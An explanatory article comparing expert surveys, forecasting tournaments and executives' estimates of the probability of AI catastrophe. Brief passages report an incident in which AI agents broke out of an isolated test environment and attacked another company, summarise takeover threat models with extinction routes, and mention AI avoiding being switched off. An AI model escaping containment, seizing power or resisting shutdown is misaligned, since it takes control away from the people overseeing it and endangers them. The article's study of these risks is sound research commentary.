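# How Big Is the Catastrophic Risk from AI? Comparing Expert Estimates and Executives' Warnings

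## What does a probability of AI catastrophe measure?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems to human intentions, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Many people asked whether that could be right, among them the reporters behind the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

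A probability of AI catastrophe is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is one person's estimate, or a group's average, of the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or some comparable disaster. The estimates that Axios collected in *Here's how AI could kill us all* go as high as 99.99%, while other researchers think the danger is remote. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, and some comes from people using p(doom) for different events, over different periods and on different assumptions. Estimates can be compared only after accounting for these differences in meaning.

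### The events behind the name

Extinction is the simplest event to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as no human remaining alive. Some forecasting studies use a slightly looser definition. For example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

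Philosophers who write about "existential catastrophe" usually want the term to cover more than human extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining it as extinction and rejects the definition, partly because humanity will eventually die out whatever happens. The term also has to cover disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as humanity permanently losing any real influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic way of regaining it. People could be alive and even prosperous in such a world. It could also come about without violence, if institutions handed over one decision after another until nobody could reverse the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki treat irreversible collapse as a separate case, in which people survive but lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation.

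Surveys often combine these outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who thinks extinction nearly impossible and disempowerment fairly likely can give the same answer as one who thinks the reverse, so readers can't work out the probability of extinction alone from the combined figure.

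The term "AI takeover" describes who holds power and doesn't specify how many people die. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses it for cases in which AI systems seize effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. This definition excludes cases in which the AIs gain that power by making deals with humans and largely keeping them. It would also exclude a small group of people ruling the world through obedient AI, although they might well disempower everyone else.

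Forecasting panels tend to ask about deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, LEAP, defines a global catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. At today's population, that is over 800 million deaths. Such an event could still leave seven billion people alive and in control of their own affairs. The same round included a much smaller "harm event", defined as 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. These thresholds differ greatly in severity, since a single airliner crash could kill 50 people, but $100 billion in damage would take one of the costliest disasters on record. A forecaster can think a harm event more likely than not by 2050, as the median LEAP expert does, and still put the probability of extinction close to zero.

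Definitions of "catastrophic" vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* records one proposal that sets a global catastrophe at 10 million lives lost or $10 trillion in damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the population. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, and the summary in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds civilisation-scale intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. By that definition, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. This result doesn't confirm Hubinger's figure, because he had in mind a death toll about 8,000 times the study's threshold of a million.

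### Time horizon and annual rate

A probability needs a deadline. To compare figures with different deadlines, a reader can convert each into a yearly risk, on the assumption that the risk is the same every year. Surviving a period of *n* years means surviving each year in turn, so if *R* is the risk over the whole period,

annual risk = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*).

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, applied this method to the 2022 tournament's forecasts. A 10% risk over ten years is roughly 1.05% a year, because the tenth root of 0.90 is about 0.9895. A 10% risk by 2100, counted from 2026, is spread over 74 years and is roughly 0.14% a year. Two people who both say "10%" could therefore differ by a factor of more than seven in the annual risk they expect. If the higher rate continued to 2100, the total risk would be about 54%, while the lower rate gives a total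 of 1.4% over ten years.

The constant rate is only a device for comparison, and forecasters need not believe in it. Hubinger probably does not. Financial Express's *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that he also called the risk from present models low, which is hard to reconcile with a flat 1% a year starting now. His estimate makes more sense if most of the danger falls late in the decade, after far more capable systems exist. Forecasters can show how they expect the risk to change over time by giving estimates for several dates. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked for such estimates for both extinction and the death of 10% of humanity, as Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

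Deadlines may matter less to respondents than they should. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports that in the 2023 survey, the 1,321 researchers whose question had no deadline gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, while a separate group of 655 asked about the next 100 years gave the same median and a mean of 14.4%. Perhaps most people who saw the open-ended version already had the coming century in mind. Or perhaps they had a general sense of alarm and chose a number to match it, in which case converting their answers to an annual rate would imply more precision than the answers had.

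### Conditional estimates

An unconditional estimate covers every way the future might go, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. A conditional estimate assumes that something else is true, so quoting it without that condition leaves out part of the forecast. In the LEAP round, the median expert put the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, while slow progress means AI that is a capable assistant to human workers.

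Calculating an unconditional risk requires the probability of each scenario. In *Introducing LEAP*, experts on average gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. Rapid progress contributes 0.23 × 10%, or 2.3 percentage points, and slow progress 0.28 × 2%, or about 0.6. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, it adds between 1 and 4.9 points, for a total of about 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with medians and uses separate rounds of questions, but it shows how much a conditional 10% can differ from the unconditional figure.

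Faster AI explains only part of the difference between the two conditional figures. A forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation or fiercer competition between states, and those assumptions affect the estimate too.

Some estimates also depend on assumptions about how people respond to the danger. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* first assumed that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific safeguards. When they assumed practical mitigations instead, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. An unconditional forecast has to include a guess about this response, so someone who expects governments to step in after an early accident may give a low probability while agreeing with more worried forecasters about the technology.

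| Estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Whose number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% (Hubinger, via CBS News) | Every human dies | Ten years | None stated | One researcher |
| 10% (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median expert |
| Above 10% for each of 18 risks (MIT) | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | No new safeguards | Mean of experts |

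### From takeover to extinction

A forecaster's p(doom) depends on whether "doom" means AI takeover or human extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives AI takeover a 35% chance within ten years and accepts Redwood Research's guess that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. The chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction is then 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%. A newspaper could accurately report this person's p(doom) as either 35% or 9%.

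The Redwood Research post also puts the expected share of living people who die after a takeover at around 50%. That gives a randomly chosen person alive today about a 17.5% chance of dying as a result of takeover. This is twice the extinction figure because many people could die even if humanity survives.

However, the two probabilities cover different periods. The 35% is the chance of a takeover in the next ten years, while the 25% is the chance that a takeover causes extinction within 300 years, according to a footnote to the post. So the 9% is the chance that a takeover happens in the next ten years and eventually causes human extinction. The chance of extinction within those ten years must be lower. The 9% also excludes extinction by other routes, such as a human group using AI to build a weapon, which a full extinction estimate would have to include.

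The 25% is also a rough figure. The post's author calls it a guess in "pretty low-effort notes" and builds it mainly from three routes: about 15% from industrial expansion that destroys the conditions for human life, about 4% from AI systems that actively want people dead, and about 5% from the struggle for power itself. The estimate depends heavily on whether such systems would care about humans even slightly, because the author thinks keeping people alive would take very few of their resources. A commenter found even slight care much less likely, which would raise the estimate. With a conditional figure of 10%, the forecaster's extinction estimate drops to 3.5%; with 90%, it rises to 31.5%. The author doubts that a shift of that size should change what anyone does, since humanity loses control of its future either way. That is a fair point about priorities, but a reader who sees 3.5% and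 31.5% in two headlines may still wrongly conclude that the forecasters disagree about whether AI will take over.

### Degrees of belief

Analysts can estimate the probability of car accidents or house fires by counting past cases. They can't do that for AI catastrophe, so every figure here is a subjective probability, a degree of belief expressed as a number. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) use the term in the title of their paper on the 2022 tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for arriving at such a number. Each person weighs the pace of AI development, the difficulty of controlling AI and the quality of governance differently. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself given an estimate of 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their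 gut feeling", Axios reported.

Even a probability based on a gut feeling can have a definite meaning. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability considers it as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. Among other things, this commits them to a probability of at least 10% for any broader event that includes it. Readers don't need to know anything about AI to see that someone who gives extinction 10% and "extinction or disempowerment" 5% has made a mistake.

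Probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, when a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it should rain on about one in ten of those days. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which are not available for existential risk. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes it as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback". Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% probability of extinction within ten years and another gives 1%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it doesn't, the first forecaster gave survival a 90% probability and the second gave it 99%, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

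### Median and mean

The median and mean of a group's estimates can differ widely. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5%, but their mean is 16.3% because the two highest answers make up nearly three quarters of the total. If the highest answer rose from 70% to 100%, the mean would rise by three percentage points and the median would not change.

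The researchers in the 2023 survey gave answers much like these. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares their responses with those of 241 language models. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Neither average is the correct one. The median gives the position of a typical respondent but is unaffected by how worried the most worried are, so quoting it alone can make the field look calm. The mean is the probability for a reader who trusts every respondent equally, but quoting only that figure can make a minority's alarm look like the common view.

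Grilo found that seven of 163 forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI extinction a probability of exactly 0. Taken literally, this means no evidence could ever change their minds. Zeros also distort the geometric mean, another common average, which multiplies the answers together before taking a root. One zero among a thousand answers makes the result zero.

When answers spread evenly, the median and mean coincide, whether or not the answers are accurate. The language models in Kauk's study had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, and he thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question as the researchers, but in ranges instead of exact figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range and a mean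 of 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend the event, answered more than two years after the researchers, and saw a question with an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development. Their median was about ten times the researchers', a far wider gap than any choice between median and mean would produce.

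## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

Newspaper reports on what "AI researchers" think about catastrophe often draw on one series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace, who leads a research project called AI Impacts, ran it four times. Her team writes to everyone it can reach who has published in a set of leading AI conferences and journals, regardless of their fame or views on risk. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

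In surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of highly advanced AI would be "extremely bad" (e.g. human extinction). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results, in which the median for "extremely good" was 20%. Half of the 2016 respondents gave the argument for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid runaway in the abilities of AI systems, at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the 2022 results and adds that Zhang and colleagues found 2% with a similar question.

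### The 2024 round

Grace's team collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. About 10%, or 2,052 people, replied. The team then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, and their mean was 18.3%. The 2023 respondents had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

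Opinion moved much less than the doubling of the median suggests. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median is either 5% or 10% and jumps from one to the other when a few people near the middle change their minds. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording, as IFLScience reported. In 2024, the share was 51% across 1,489 answers to all the wordings combined. That share therefore grew by at most ten percentage points, and probably by less. The mean, which doesn't jump like the median, rose by about two points.

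About half of the 2024 respondents gave less than a 10% chance, but 26% gave at least a 25% chance, far above the median. Their answers are too spread out for either "researchers think there is a one in ten chance" or "most researchers aren't worried" to describe the group well.

The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect later events such as the cyber test of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that incident alongside the same survey results.

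### Four ways of asking

Every respondent who finishes the survey estimates the chance of something like extinction twice. The first estimate comes from the five-outcome question, which tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market on the survey's next result, reproduces the question's text. The answers are conditional on such machines existing, so a researcher who doubts that they ever will can still give a high number.

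At the end of the survey each respondent gets one of three direct questions, at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the survey, prints all three. They share an outcome, extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and differ in what leads to it:

- The general question is how likely "future AI advances" are to cause that outcome.
- The control question replaces those words with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
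- The 100-year question is the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end.

In 2023 the median was 5% for the general question, 5% for the 100-year question and 10% for the control question. These figures are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could end in extinction. People could also use an obedient system to build a weapon, so the control question should have a lower median than the general question. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but they were assigned at random, so the groups should have held similar views.

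The control question probably drew the higher estimate because it describes a concrete scenario to people who would not have thought of one themselves. It is hard to say whether this makes the 10% better or worse than the 5%. The scenario could improve estimates by reminding people of a real danger, but it could also make an unlikely event feel likely, and the survey can't separate these effects.

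Respondents were a little less worried on the five-outcome question, where 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad result. This may be partly because they had to divide 100% among the outcomes, so they could see that raising the chance of disaster meant lowering the chance of other outcomes. The direct questions didn't require that comparison.

Wording has a far larger effect on dates. In the 2024 round, the researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098. The two milestones sound nearly identical, and Portfolio reports that the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap. By comparison, the estimates for catastrophe, which range from 5% to 10%, look fairly steady.

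Grace concludes from the four questions that the median researcher gives extinction or a similar outcome at least a 5% chance. This lower bound is easier to defend than any single figure, because anyone who gives a 5% chance to such an outcome within 100 years, or to one caused by loss of control, must give at least 5% to one from any AI cause at any time.

### Who replies

Most of the people Grace contacts don't respond, and in 2023 the response rate was 15%. One reader who commented on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey doubted that a survey with so few responses could be worth much. The reader argued that researchers who see little danger in AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did.

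The response rate alone can't rule out that respondents were more worried than the researchers who didn't respond. If everyone who didn't respond to the 2024 invitation would have given less than 10%, the share giving 10% or more would fall from 51% to about 5%. Judging how likely such a bias is requires evidence about who doesn't respond and why.

Grace's first reply is that the response rate is normal. AI Impacts cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% overall and led Grace to expect something near 10% for mailings of more than 20,000. That is a fair answer to the criticism that the team did its job badly, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased.

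Her evidence on the invitation is more useful. The invitation describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk, so people who find talk of extinction silly have little reason to ignore it. About 15% of those who open the survey leave without answering anything, and many of them probably leave before the third page, where extinction first comes up. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. If the subject put people off, more of them should have quit when they reached it. Grace also calculates a worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the final extinction question were the least worried people in the sample. The 2023 median would still have been 5%.

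Some researchers might recognise her name or the organisations behind the survey and guess what it is about. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its alarm about AI. Researchers replied at about the same rate whichever logo they saw, 8% to 9% before reminders. She admits this wasn't a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

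The best evidence that an excess of worried volunteers didn't skew the results comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal". Those who said "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. The median therefore can't be due to people who want to spread alarm about AI, since it is the same without them.

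This test works less well in the other direction, because people who refused on the grounds that such surveys are harmful or foolish aren't in the data. Grace knows of a few such people. In 2024 the invitation included a link for explaining a refusal, and two of the 12 people who used it objected partly to the consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve people out of many thousands is too few to support an estimate either way.

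Differences in response rates between demographic groups had little effect on the survey's results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate pulled the overall estimate down.

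If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as everyone else to reply in 2024, their true share would be about 34%, rather than the 51% in the survey. That would be a stronger skew than Grace measured for any demographic group. The median would drop back below 10%, but about a third of the field would still see at least a 10% chance of disaster. Her evidence comes mostly from the 2023 round, though, and the lower response rate in 2024 leaves more room for error.

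### Researchers the invitations don't reach

Staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are missing for a different reason. The team finds people through their papers at the six venues, where these companies publish less and less. The 2024 survey team itself thinks it has too few of these staff, according to Portfolio. Grace's replies to critics don't address the problem.

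A fuller sample could move the result in either direction. People inside these companies see the strongest systems first, and some took the job because the risk worried them. Others have large shareholdings and would rather not believe their work is dangerous. In 2023, researchers in industry and in universities both gave median estimates of at least 5%, but "industry" includes thousands of people who have never worked on a frontier model.

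In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but these don't fill the gap either. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and SMARTmania notes that members of safety teams are overrepresented. An anonymous survey of every technical employee at the largest developers would be more useful than another survey of conference authors.

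### What respondents have in mind

Grace agrees that the event is vague. She chose the wording to include futures that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if some people survive. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5% or 10%, because some respondents wrote in about other dangers and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. The 10% from 2024 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the median researcher's estimate for extinction alone. Headlines that report it as "a 10% chance of extinction" overstate what the respondents said.

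Another criticism, raised in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is the survey's link to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and has come to treat AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Critics in the article say that the movement's interest in speculative futures draws attention from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that the framing of the extinction question promotes alarm.

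Grace replies that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of it goes to respondents, about 2,000 people at $50 each, and that spending $100,000 to reduce bias would make little sense if she wanted biased results. These points answer a charge of dishonesty better than they answer the suspicion that people who already worry about extinction will write questions that bring it to mind. The question order helps her there, because half of the 2023 respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. She also had test respondents talk through the questions aloud, which should have exposed the worst misreadings.

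People may also say "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Karger and colleagues found some support for this in a separate experiment. They showed one group examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

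Grace replies that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5. She adds that the many respondents who gave 10%, 20% or 50% can't all have meant something tiny. She also doubts that the effect is common, because people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI's social impacts should by then have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates. Their estimates were similar to other people's or somewhat higher.

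These are good reasons to think researchers don't type 5% merely out of habit, but they don't show that researchers reasoned much about the number. If those who can barely remember discussing the subject give the same median as the full sample, 5% may simply be the answer people give for something they consider unlikely but too serious to dismiss. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She values them mainly because they disprove a claim she used to hear, that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey is strong evidence against that claim but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

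### Why other groups give other numbers

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders and prominent thinkers on AI safety and existential risk, answered a survey about that risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. That median is two and a half times the ESPAI figure, although the general ESPAI question, unlike the summit's, has no deadline.

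Safety specialists may give higher estimates because they know something other researchers don't, but self-selection could produce the same gap even if they know no more. In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more, so the median among those who gave at least 10% was about 25%. The summit's median is what one would expect if people went into AI safety only when they already saw at least a 10% risk, and were otherwise ordinary researchers. This doesn't prove that self-selection caused the gap, but the higher figure can't count as a more expert estimate without further evidence that specialists judge the risk better.

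The Harvard audience gave even higher estimates, with a median in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection first among the likely reasons for the difference from ESPAI. The answer ranges also contribute by making the result less precise. People who thought the chance was 41% or 59% would have chosen the same range, which the study counts as 50%. However, this imprecision can't explain a gap this large.

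At the other extreme, Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is probably the 2025 study by O'Donovan and colleagues. Grace describes that study as 53% larger than her 2023 survey, which implies about 4,250 respondents. If it is the same study, only 4% of the people invited took part, well below ESPAI's response rate.

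The 3% is consistent with ESPAI because the question measures only people's main concern, and a danger can be well worth worrying about without being the main one. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of disaster at some unknown date can sensibly name faked videos as the main concern if they are spreading every week. The 2024 ESPAI respondents, who gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 10%, ranked their worries in much this way. Portfolio reports that 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

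Other experts also mix the two kinds of worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They placed false information among the five most severe harms of the next five years, alongside dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive pressure, and the concentration of power.

Researchers who fear a catastrophe can still be optimistic overall. AI Impacts reported that 68% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, yet nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This helps make sense of a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

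Views on policy vary just as much. In 2024, 34% of ESPAI respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% wanted it slower. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more about research, with 72% in favour of more work on AI safety.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one cluster see AI as a tool that people can control, while those in the other see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Of all the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals,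 such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

Field takes the pattern as a sign that safety researchers need to explain their basic concepts better, which assumes that learning the concepts makes people more concerned. The cause could equally run the other way, with people who find the danger plausible reading about it and picking up the vocabulary, while people who find it far-fetched spend their time on something else. In that case, the skeptics' unfamiliarity with the concepts isn't evidence that they are wrong about the danger.

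ESPAI only mildly supports the idea that knowing more about AI risk raises researchers' estimates of it, since those who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates at most somewhat higher than others'. A proper test would be to teach the concepts to a random half of a group of researchers and then compare the two halves' estimates.

The table lists the main results, with medians from 5% to about 50%. Only two pairs of rows differ mainly in date: the ESPAI questions of 2016 and 2022, and the general ESPAI questions of 2023 and 2024.

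| Population | Date | Event | Horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors (ESPAI) | 2016 | Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | Long run | 5% | – |
| AI authors (ESPAI) | 2022 | Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | Long run | 5% | – |
| AI authors (ESPAI, general question) | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
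| AI authors (ESPAI, 100-year question) | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI authors (ESPAI, general question) | December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI development | None | 40–60% | 50.5% |

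## What do forecasting panels find, and why do their members disagree?

Researchers can finish a survey like ESPAI in one sitting, and they get no extra reward for answering carefully. Members of forecasting panels spend weeks or months on the questions, write out their reasons and read other people's. So far, this has barely brought their views on AI risk closer together, which suggests that they don't disagree mainly because they haven't thought about the risk or heard the other side's arguments.

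### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Eighty were experts, of whom 32 worked on AI and the rest on nuclear, biological, climate or general long-run risks. The other 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The tournament had four stages, and forecasters first answered alone, then worked in teams. Experts and superforecasters began to argue with each other only after the first team stage.

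The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for long-range questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonus payments for people who did this well and also wrote persuasive explanations. The idea is that people trying to predict the views of careful people will look for considerations that would persuade them. Some evidence suggests that people who score well this way also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for questions about 2100.

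According to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. The forecasters also estimated the chance of extinction by earlier dates:

| Median forecaster in the XPT | AI extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
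|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, but 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. The two groups therefore disagree most about whether AI could kill everyone soon. The superforecasters' answers also depend only partly on when they expect powerful AI. When the organisers asked them to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still a third of what the experts gave without that assumption. (The 0.225% comes from a separate survey after the tournament, which is why it differs from the 0.38%.)

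Differences within each group were much larger than the gap between the medians, so few members of either group would share its median view. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Nearly all the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones.

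Some of this spread probably reflects temperament as much as beliefs about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear war. It also found that forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. Perhaps people with better judgment see less danger, but very worried forecasters who assume that others share their worry would also lose points under reciprocal scoring, even if they were right about the danger.

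The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, because few academics would spend months debating the end of the world with strangers. Nobody has tested this. The group's makeup is a reason not to treat the 3% as the view of AI experts in general, but it doesn't show that the figure is too high.

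### Why nobody changed their mind

Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although forecasters had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. Discussion took place in written threads, feedback could take more than a week to arrive, and many were tired of the project by the time experts and superforecasters met. The tournament also had 59 questions, so participants could give the extinction arguments only part of their attention.

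Others thought the participants didn't know the arguments well enough. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, suspected that many of them had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he wasn't ready to argue with people who thought the recent advances were hype. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people held that view.

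If these explanations are right, a smaller group with more time and better conversations should agree more. The Institute brought together such a group in April and May 2023.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The follow-up was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that helped fund the project, recommended many of them.

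The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century could be decisive, and most attended question sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median skeptic put in 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median worried participant put in 31.

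Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Camp | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

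Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Those three, one of whom went from 60% to 30%, would presumably have lowered their estimates without talking to a skeptic.

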